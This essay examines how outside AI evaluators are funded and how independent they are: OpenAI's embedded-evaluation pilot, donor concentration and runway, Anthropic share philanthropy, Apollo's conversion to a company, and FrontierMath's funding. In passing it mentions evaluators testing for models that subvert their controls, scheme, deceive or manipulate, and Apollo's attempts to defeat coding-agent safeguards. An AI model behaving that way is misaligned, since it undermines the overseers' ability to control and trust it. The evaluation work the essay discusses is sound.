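In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside tester but works inside a developer, with access close to that of the developer's own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a lab that studies the behavior of AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes the inner workings of models).

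Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

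Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the disclosure rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

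These terms are better than the general approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, because readers should at least be able to see where the gaps are. The rule about employees is still a serious restriction, because if an employee told Apollo about a problem that left no written record, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI is providing staff support and computing for the pilot. OpenAI probably pays Apollo a fee as well, since it offers compensation to all its assessors and Apollo normally charges a market price. Six people working for four months make two staff-years, which is about $400,000 in base pay at the middle of Apollo's advertised range, or $930,000 at AVERI's budgeted rate, which also covers overheads. If OpenAI paid the higher sum and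 Apollo's annual income were $10 million, the pilot would account for 9% of that income.

Supplying the computing may give OpenAI more influence than paying the fee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if developers pay little attention to their findings. A developer that supplies the computing decides how many experiments an evaluator can run, so it could keep the evaluator from collecting enough evidence to publish much, even without restricting publication.

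Apollo says its access is too narrow. According to EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI saw the job as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it took part. Researchers at another organization, Nightingale, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

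This case shows both the power that developers have and its limits. Apollo accepted terms that it considered inadequate, presumably because the alternative was to learn less or nothing. But it then criticized those terms in public, with months of the pilot still to go, even though OpenAI is the developer it has worked with most. Fear of losing OpenAI has not kept Apollo quiet about access, but it is impossible to know before the reports come out whether that fear will affect what Apollo writes about the models.

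The other assessments differ in length and purpose. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

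NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce also said its access fell short of the "employee-level" standard. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge but is glad that it voluntarily let in credible testers who are doing useful work.

OpenAI also has a say in when the public hears about problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. Security researchers commonly do the same, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for waiting is weaker when a finding concerns a model's general tendency to deceive, because that may take months to fix and the model's users might want to know about it at once.

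### A supplier that lost its developers

No outside tester is known to have lost several developers at once, but Scale AI, a much larger supplier, came close. It sold human-labeled training data to most of the leading developers. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, and that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale too, though it had started before the deal.

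Customers worried that Meta could learn about their research through Scale, since the data a developer orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its models. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Its new chief executive, Jason Droege, said Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, so losing customers may explain only part of the cuts.

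A limit on fee dependence would not have protected Scale very well. According to Reuters, Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of its $870 million revenue, which is only slightly above the accountants' 15% threshold. Such a limit reduces the damage when one client leaves for its own reasons, but it helps much less when several leave together for the same reason, as rival developers are quite likely to do.

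Scale's case differs from a small tester's in several ways. Its customers left because a competitor had bought into the company, not because it had published something they disliked. They still needed training data and had to buy it from other suppliers, whereas a developer that drops an outside tester may not need to replace it, because most outside testing is voluntary. Scale also had government and other business customers and the backing of a very rich shareholder. A tester that lost its developers would lose access to unreleased models as well as any fees.

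The closest equivalent for a tester would be a sale to a developer or a large investment by one. Apollo's rules prohibit such investments. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI's rivals would have had much the same reason to stop working with it as Google had to leave Scale.

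## Dependence on a few funders, and what happens when one leaves

Nonprofit testers that take no money from developers depend mostly on donors. Large donors often give grants that last a year or more, so a tester usually knows when a grant will end but may not know whether the donor will renew it.

When one donor leaves, how much a tester loses depends largely on its revenue concentration, meaning how much of its income comes from a few sources. The tester must then find a replacement within its runway, the number of months it can keep spending before its money runs out.

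### How long the money lasts

Based on the ProPublica figures, METR's reserves at the end of 2024 would last an estimated 7.9 months if METR received no more money and could spend all of its reserves on whatever it needed.

Pledges can make a charity's finances stronger than its accounts show. Many large gifts are multi-year grants, which the donor promises up front and pays in installments. US charities record an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it. If an installment depends on a condition, such as reaching a research milestone, they leave it out until they have met the condition. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million in October 2024. METR's revenue for the whole year was only $13.6 million, which can't include the full $17 million, so METR probably had more money on the way than its net assets suggest.

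An organization is in a weaker position when donors restrict how it can spend their money. If donors had reserved $2 million of METR's $5.4 million for one project, the rest would have covered only five months of spending at the usual rate. Net assets can also include promised donations that have not yet arrived, which cannot pay this month's salaries.

A tester that loses one funder usually keeps some income from others. Its runway is then:

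reserves ÷ (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

The table applies this to a hypothetical tester with $5 million in reserves and $1 million a month in both income and spending.

| Income lost | Runway with no cuts | Runway after an immediate 20% cut in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 months | No limit, because income covers spending |
| 40% | 12.5 months | 25 months |
| 60% | 8.3 months | 12.5 months |
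| 80% | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 6.3 months |

Early cuts can be much smaller than late ones. If the tester has lost 60% of its income and wants to last 18 months without new donors, it has to cut spending by 32% immediately, or by 48% if it first waits six months in the hope of a new grant.

The tester must also keep enough money to close down. If notice pay, the rest of its lease and final accounts would cost $1.5 million, it has 5.8 months before it must decide whether to close, and a large grant can easily take that long to arrange. If the 20% cut takes effect only after three months, because laid-off staff are working out their notice, the runway is 11 months instead of 12.5. A departing funder can help by continuing to pay for six months after announcing its decision, which gives the tester 14.3 months from the announcement instead of 8.3.

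Staff may leave before any layoffs, since a researcher who hears that the money will last eight months can apply to a frontier developer the same day. Each departure saves a salary but can lose the organization more than that in funding. Suppose a researcher who costs $40,000 a month leaves, and a donor then stops paying $150,000 a month for the project that researcher led. The gap between spending and income grows from $600,000 a month to $710,000, and the money lasts about seven months instead of eight.

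### Whether varied income protects a charity

In 1991, Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed a way to identify charities that would have to cut their services soon after a financial shock. They looked for four warning signs: low net assets compared with revenue, few sources of income, a small surplus or a loss, and low administrative costs. Low administrative costs count as a weakness because a charity with little overhead has little to trim before it must cut services. They considered a charity at risk if it fell in the worst fifth on any of these measures.

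A charity's revenue concentration score is the sum of the squares of each source's share of its income. A charity with a single source scores 1, and one with four equal sources scores 0.25. METR's score for 2024 is 0.99, close to the worst possible, because nearly all of its revenue came from donations. Its net assets and surplus look healthy, at 40% of revenue each.

The concentration score is misleading for METR because it treats all donations as one source. METR names 17 donors or groups of donors on its website, including the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and they would not all leave for the same reason. A score calculated donor by donor would be lower, but METR doesn't list the size of each gift there.

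Later research modestly supports the case for varied income. In 2009, Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater found that US nonprofits with more varied income had steadier revenue. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 studies in 2019 and found a small positive link between varied income and financial health. But William Foster and Gail Fine reported in 2007 that most of the US nonprofits that had grown very large since 1970 had done so by concentrating on one type of funding.

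These findings are compatible, since a charity can grow faster by getting very good at one kind of fundraising and still be more vulnerable if that kind stops bringing in money. But this research mostly counts types of income, such as donations, fees and investments, because those are what tax returns show. It therefore offers little evidence on whether a tester funded by donations is safer with ten donors than with two. Judging by the runway formula, ten donors are safer, as long as they don't all leave together.

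### The largest grants to testers

| Tester | Amount | Period | Known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $50.1 million in listed gifts | June 2022 to October 2026 | 96% from Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments | 2025 | Five principal supporters |
| METR | About $17 million | Announced October 2024 | The Audacious Project |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 | Donors, but no AI companies |

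Epoch AI has the clearest dependence on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of the gifts for which Epoch AI lists amounts, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. The concentration score for these gifts is 0.91, equivalent to about 1.1 equal donors. These figures exclude contract income, small gifts and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, so Coefficient's share of Epoch AI's total income must be somewhat lower.

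Epoch AI's largest listed gift from a donor other than Coefficient is $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another Epoch AI donor. Replacing Coefficient's October grant would take 38 gifts of that size.

Coefficient made its previous large grant to Epoch AI, $8.5 million, 18 months before the October grant. If Epoch AI spends the new grant at the same rate as the previous one, it will last about four years. Epoch AI probably intends to grow, in which case the money will run out sooner and the next grant will have to be even larger.

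FAR.AI says its diverse funding will help it "weather funding environment changes". *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters but not how much each one committed. Five equal supporters would give a concentration score of 0.20, but if one supplied 80% and the others 5% each, the score would be 0.65. The five are also not entirely separate, since one of them, Coefficient Giving, has funded another, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

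METR's $17 million was its share of about $38 million that The Audacious Project raised for joint work with RAND, a large research nonprofit. The initiative brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. Relying on these donors can be like relying on a single funder, because they choose grantees together and could drop one together.

METR later secured around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*, for work that includes risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024. It would cover METR's current technical and operations staff, at an estimated $15 million a year, for almost five years.

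METR will probably spend the money faster. Spending it over three years would mean about $24 million a year, nearly three times as much as in 2024. METR would then have a far larger payroll and need to raise a similar sum again. A large grant therefore postpones a tester's dependence on its donors, and can increase it if the tester uses the money to grow. But a well-known tester can raise a great deal without taking money from AI companies, as METR has.

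### Coefficient Giving's place in the field

Coefficient Giving recommends grants mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and says that other funders could correct their blind spots. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year.

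Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents, depends heavily on philanthropic funding. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

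*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a single dominant funder "a single point of failure" because so many organizations rely on its assets and reputation. The essay also argues that people thinking independently in separate organizations hedge their bets better than the same people in one office. If there were two large funders, a tester misjudged by one could apply to the other.

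Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees try to protect themselves by keeping any one funder to a minority of their income. Coefficient points out that this creates an implicit match. If a tester takes no more than half of its money from Coefficient, each new dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient.

The same rule can double a loss. Suppose a tester gets $5 million a year from Coefficient and $5 million from other funders, and one of the others, which gave $2 million a year, leaves. The tester can now accept only $3 million from Coefficient, so its income falls from $10 million to $6 million. It could avoid this by suspending the rule, but then it would depend on Coefficient for more than half of its income just when disagreeing with Coefficient would be riskiest.

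A tester can also run short of money even when no funder has decided against supporting it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that too few people are available to assess grants, and that losing one grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. In the comments on the post, a Coefficient grantmaker explains that some good organizations have funding gaps because they are waiting in a queue for renewal, and others because they want to diversify but money from elsewhere is scarcer. If a grant that supplied 60% of the hypothetical tester's income arrived three months late, the tester would use up $1.8 million of its $5 million reserve.

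People disagree about whether other donors follow when a large funder leaves. One commenter on the same forum suggested in 2025 that a major funder's withdrawal had led other donors to leave CAIP, a policy group, one after another, but called this unconfirmed. Another replied that several funders had considered CAIP and turned it down for their own reasons. Either way, a testing organization would be wise to assume that its remaining donors will at least ask why a large one left.

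### Funders who own shares in developers

Much of the money behind safety philanthropy comes from technology shares, and some of it from shares in the companies that testers examine. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now builds frontier models. He also invested early in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes a personal financial motive to protect Anthropic, but a rise in its shares can still provide more money for grants.

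Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic and has described his approach as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Smith expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI philanthropy.

Coefficient also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it also shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation.

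#### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make these ties much more important. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels through which its shares may reach charities:

- Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share, to a fund that it owns. It has not said when the fund will start distributing money.
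- Employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more, both valued at $95 a share. Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one.
- The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can revoke them.

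Without the founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion four days later, when the price had fallen to $87.64. Fortune reported in early December that the shares had climbed to about 45% above the offer price, which would make the total nearly $200 billion. These swings are far larger than the combined needs of all the testers. Even 0.1% of $144 billion would pay for METR's current technical and operations staff for more than nine years.

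Very little of this money can have reached testers yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend gifts to charities. These funds have no minimum yearly payout, so the money could stay there for years. A tester that hires now because it expects this money would be taking a considerable risk.

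Safety philanthropy already depends partly on AI shares and will probably depend on them much more by the end of 2027. Outsiders can't calculate the exact percentage because Good Ventures and the other funders don't publish how much of their grant money comes from each holding.

#### Donors who could all lose money together

Having several donors offers less protection if they all own the same shares. Suppose four donors each supply a quarter of the hypothetical tester's income, and three of them hold most of their wealth in Anthropic. The concentration score is only 0.25, but it rises to 0.63 if those three are treated as one source. If Anthropic's share price halved and the three cut their gifts in proportion, the tester would lose 37.5% of its income and have a runway of 13.3 months.

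The loss would be smaller if the donors had already sold their shares or kept giving at the same rate from savings. It would be larger for a tester that, like Epoch AI, also held some AI stocks. Epoch AI reasons that gains on these stocks give it more to spend when its work matters most. That is sound for a boom, but a slump could shrink its savings and its donors' wealth at the same time.

#### METR's refusal of employees' gifts

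METR has tightened its rules on gifts from developers' employees in stages. It used to cap these gifts at half its funding, which would have allowed up to $6.8 million a year at its 2024 revenue. In March 2026, Transformer reported that METR refused money from AI companies' executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR now refuses all gifts from developers' employees.

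The change will cut METR off from what may become the largest source of new money in its field. It also fits Anthropic's safety policy, which, as updated in February 2026, calls for reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic, according to Transformer. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for organizations that might do these reviews. Taking these donations, which may be the easiest to attract, could therefore make a tester look unsuitable to review Anthropic.

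METR's rule does not remove every tie. It doesn't mention former employees, who may own just as many shares. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Transformer expects these pooled funds to attract donations from Anthropic staff. Employees who give this way don't decide whether METR gets the money, so they have little influence over it, but METR's income could still depend on Anthropic's share price.

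Other testers may be less strict. According to Transformer, FAR.AI had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees as of March. If Anthropic's staff give generously, testers that accept their gifts could grow much faster than METR and compete with it for researchers.

### Funding shocks since 2022

The largest shock so far came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its foundation had promised grants to many AI safety groups, and some had already made plans that relied on the money.

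In 2022, METR was still a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and had concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC said this was fairly easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended a grant to ARC of exactly $1.25 million over two years, which it dates to November 2022. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, but ARC ended up relying more on the largest remaining funder.

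Having to return money is worse than losing a renewal because it reduces reserves as well as income. If the hypothetical tester lost a donor that supplied 40% of its income and also had to return $2 million, its runway would be 7.5 months instead of 12.5. Donations from Anthropic's employees should be less likely to be clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that creditors could not reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed.

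The FTX collapse also showed that a donor that becomes insolvent may not pay the rest of a multi-year grant. ProPublica (2022) had expected $5 million over three years from the family foundation of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics. It received only $1.6 million, which it agreed to return. ProPublica, a large newsroom with many other donors, kept operating.

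#### Apart Research's appeal

Apart Research runs research hackathons and trains new AI safety researchers. It does some research on evaluations and has helped testers recruit, though it is not one of the leading testers. It says that one participant in a hackathon it held with METR in 2024 later joined METR's technical staff.

In 2025, Apart tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to cover eight staff and other costs for a year. It warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* includes a reply from Apart explaining what had gone wrong. Apart relied for general support mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund rated Apart's application highly but turned it down because the fund was itself short of money. Open Philanthropy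 had also given less than Apart hoped. Apart admitted that it had planned its growth assuming its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

Apart could get restricted grants for particular research projects fairly easily, including from OpenAI's nonprofit, but those grants could not keep the rest of the organization running. Testers could face the same problem, because a donor may be happy to pay for a new benchmark but less interested in paying for security engineers.

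According to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026), the appeal raised $619,921, or 65% of its target. That would have covered almost eight months of the planned budget. Apart survived, but later said it was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants without more money.

#### Closure, shrinkage and takeover

At least one AI safety group has closed for lack of funding. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to the field, announced in June 2025 that it was shutting down. By then it had spoken to 311 of these researchers and applied to all the major funders interested in its kind of work. In an earlier appeal, Arkose had said that it might have to close within weeks, and that several funders thought it fell just short of their standard. An organization can narrowly miss several funders' standards and receive no money,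 so having many possible donors is much less useful than having several actual ones.

No leading outside tester appears to have closed for lack of money. In the autumn of 2026, METR was still publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, Apollo had a team working inside OpenAI, and Epoch AI received its largest grant. But these organizations are only a few years old, and their largest funder has been increasing its spending on AI. They have not yet faced several years of falling donations.

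A tester that loses a large donor is more likely to shrink than to close, and outsiders may not notice because its name and website might look the same. Because of its fixed costs, its testing falls by a larger percentage than its income. The hypothetical tester with $4 million in fixed costs and $100,000 in extra costs per test needs $5 million a year to run ten tests. If it loses 10% of that income and keeps its fixed costs the same, it can run only five. If it loses 20%, it can't run any without laying off staff.

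Takeover is mainly a risk for companies. A developer could buy a for-profit tester that was running out of money, much as OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. It couldn't buy METR that way, because a US charity has no shareholders and its assets must stay in charitable use. But it could hire METR's staff. Ten researchers at $700,000 a year, the developer's offer in the earlier pay example, would cost $7 million a year. That is a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its listing. There is no sign that a developer has tried to hire away a tester's staff like this, but a tester with eight months of funding left would find it much harder to persuade those ten people to stay.

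## When the need for money changes what a tester does

A tester that runs short of money may have to close or shrink, but it can also survive by doing different work. Mission drift is a lasting shift of staff, money or judgment away from an organization's stated purpose. At an outside tester, researchers hired to test frontier models might spend more and more time on a commercial product, or reports on a well-paying developer might become gentler each year.

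When an organization grows, the share of its staff who test models can fall, which can look like drift. Suppose an organization has 20 researchers who all test models, and it then hires ten engineers to build a product. The share falls from 100% to 67%, but as many people test models as before. If the organization instead moves ten of the 20 researchers to the product permanently, the public gets half as much testing. That is drift if the organization still presents itself as mainly a tester. If it announces and explains the move, it has openly changed its strategy and donors who disagree can give elsewhere, but the public still loses that testing.

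Biased findings are a separate problem from drift. A tester can soften one report under pressure without changing what it works on, and an organization that spends most of its time on a product can still publish only honest test reports. But a tester that habitually softens its reports has also drifted.

Testers can face pressure to soften a report even when developers don't pay them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which takes no money from developers. Because companies give access voluntarily, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side". Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets.

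### Does commercial work crowd out testing?

The usual worry about commercial work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public-interest testing does not bring in enough money to support an organization.
2. Other work, such as selling software, pays better.
3. The other work takes staff and attention away from testing.
4. Public-interest testing therefore becomes rarer, slower or worse.

The first premise is true of some testers but not others. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months without selling anything. But donors don't pay for everything that would be useful. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To do that responsibly, it would have to buy zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would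 cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as Palisade Research spent in all of 2024.

The second premise is plausible in the long run, because only a handful of frontier developers can buy safety assessments, while any company that uses AI agents might buy software to monitor them. There is little evidence for it yet. Apollo does not appear to publish what it earns from Watcher, its monitoring product. Promptfoo, a start-up whose software helps companies test their AI applications, had raised $23 million by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. That is less than a third of METR's commitments, so a well-known tester may currently be able to raise more from donors than from investors.

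Whether the third premise holds depends on whether the testing organization is short of money or people. Suppose five researchers leave testing to work on a product that earns $3 million a year after its other costs. At AVERI's budgeted rate of $464,000 per person, that would pay for six new researchers. If the organization can find six good ones, it ends up with one more than before. If it can find only two, it ends up with three fewer. Commercial work therefore helps an organization that mainly lacks money but harms one that mainly lacks people, as METR says it now does.

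Apollo Research seems to be short of people too. In a recruitment post, it called "more hands on deck" the main thing its monitoring work needed. The post advertised four jobs on the Watcher team, including a full-stack engineer and an engineer to work with customers. Most applicants for those jobs would probably not otherwise be testing models for deception, so monitoring competes with testing mainly for researchers who could do either and for managers' time. *About Apollo* lists the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product", and the head of research under "Science".

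Research on other nonprofits doesn't show that commercial income inevitably harms them. *Nonprofit organizations in between the nonprofit and market spheres*, a review of 49 articles, reports that the literature describes many harmful effects of becoming more like a business, but also that commercial income can make a nonprofit more financially stable. In a 1999 review, Karen Froelich judged that donations and government funding tended to displace nonprofits' goals more than commercial income did. Neither review covers organizations that sell services to the companies they are supposed to scrutinize, which is the most worrying case here.

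### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 with a team of eight as a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on its behalf and giving it a legal home. Apollo wrote in its founding announcement that ideally it would be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money. It was already considering becoming a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money it could get and whether it could find a product that made AI safer. It also warned that trying to maximize profits from auditing or software would create "obvious perverse incentives".

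Apollo Research stopped being a nonprofit in January 2026. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. It did not report trouble raising donations, so by its own account it changed form to grow rather than to survive. However, an organization that had such trouble might not disclose it.

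Besides 50Y, investors in Apollo's seed round included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The round attracted more money than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo bans investments from organizations it tests, but it does not mention investors who also own shares in those organizations. It does bar staff with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation.

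The new company also needed the nonprofit project's intellectual property, such as its research tools. Donors had paid for this work, so a low price would have transferred some of the value of their gifts to the company's shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit entity the assessed amount. It has not published the price, so outsiders have to trust the valuer. The nonprofit's remaining money is meant to fund work in line with its mission, such as building up the field of evaluations. Apollo says it had told the foundations that supported it that such a change was possible.

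#### What the mission directors can and cannot prevent

Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the change, one of them reserved for a "mission director". Apollo will reserve a second when the board grows to six. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts about advanced AI.

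If each director has one vote, a mission director on a board of three decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. On a board of six, the four ordinary directors can outvote the two mission directors. Mission directors would be weakest on a board of five, where there would be only one, with 20% of the votes.

A mission director can still do a good deal without a majority. Directors normally see the company's budget and plans, so Kokotajlo should be able to notice if researchers were moving to the product team and ask why. A mission director can also argue against a contract that would compromise a test, put an objection on record or resign publicly. The other directors would know that a well-known person's resignation would probably alarm donors, researchers and developers.

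But a minority of directors can't stop the majority from cutting the research budget or accepting an offer for the company unless Apollo's charter gives them a veto, and Apollo's announcement doesn't mention one. The announcement also doesn't explain who appoints mission directors or who can remove them, which matters a lot if shareholders can replace one who objects too often. And no director can make customers pay for public-interest research.

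The law on PBCs adds only modest protection. It allows directors to accept lower profits to serve the public purpose, a choice that shareholders in an ordinary company might challenge. If Apollo is registered in Delaware, as many US companies are, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. A majority of shareholders can also vote to abandon PBC status, although the board has to propose it first.

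### Apollo's work before and after the change

| Kind of work | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI's o1 before its release; evaluations for all major developers in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra; safeguards for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents; a team of six inside OpenAI |
| Research | Interpretability; evidence that models can scheme; a study with OpenAI of training against scheming | How training produces scheming; methods for monitoring agents |
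| Products | None listed | Watcher |
| Policy | Reports on companies' internal use of AI and on loss of control | A Washington office; Senate testimony; work on companies handing decisions to AI |

The clearest change is that Apollo Research made evaluations its second research priority, behind the basic science of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals). Apollo gave a scientific reason in May, saying that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. It said evaluation campaigns would remain central because researchers need to see which behaviors appear across many models. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was a major part of Apollo's 2023 plans, but the May update does not mention it.

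This looks more like an openly chosen change of strategy than mission drift. Apollo announced and explained it, and a company chasing revenue would more likely have put its product ahead of basic research on scheming. Apollo has also kept testing. Within weeks of becoming a PBC, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and it later criticized the access OpenAI gave it for its pilot there.

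Apollo Research also kept publishing. Its *Our blog* page lists four posts between September 29 and October 1, 2026, three about embedded evaluations and one about Hobbhahn's Senate testimony. The earliest argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. In December, Apollo Research was still featuring new research on why some traits become more common when developers train models by reward.

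This evidence doesn't rule out a drift toward commercial work, because less than a year has passed and lists of publications don't show how many people do each kind of work. Watcher already monitors trillions of tokens a month, so the product team may be growing much faster than the others. If customers and investors come to supply most of Apollo's income, the board will find it harder to protect research that earns nothing.

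Watcher creates two new conflicts of interest for Apollo. Apollo planned to sell Watcher first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those could be developers whose models it tests. Its published conflict rules don't forbid such sales. A developer that bought Watcher for thousands of engineers might pay Apollo far more for it than for a test.

The other conflict could make Apollo too harsh. It has tried to defeat Anthropic's auto-mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, which are safeguards for coding agents, and says it will run more such tests. It also sells a safeguard of its own, so it could benefit if customers thought developers' safeguards were inadequate. There is no sign that this has affected its results. Exaggeration would also be risky, because the developers can try to reproduce any weakness Apollo reports.

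### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians. Readers did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's involvement became public on December 20, when the company announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

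A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set out the main criticisms in January 2025. Epoch AI had told the mathematicians to keep their problems secret and not even email about them, but many of the mathematicians didn't know who was paying. Many people had also assumed that no developer could see the answers.

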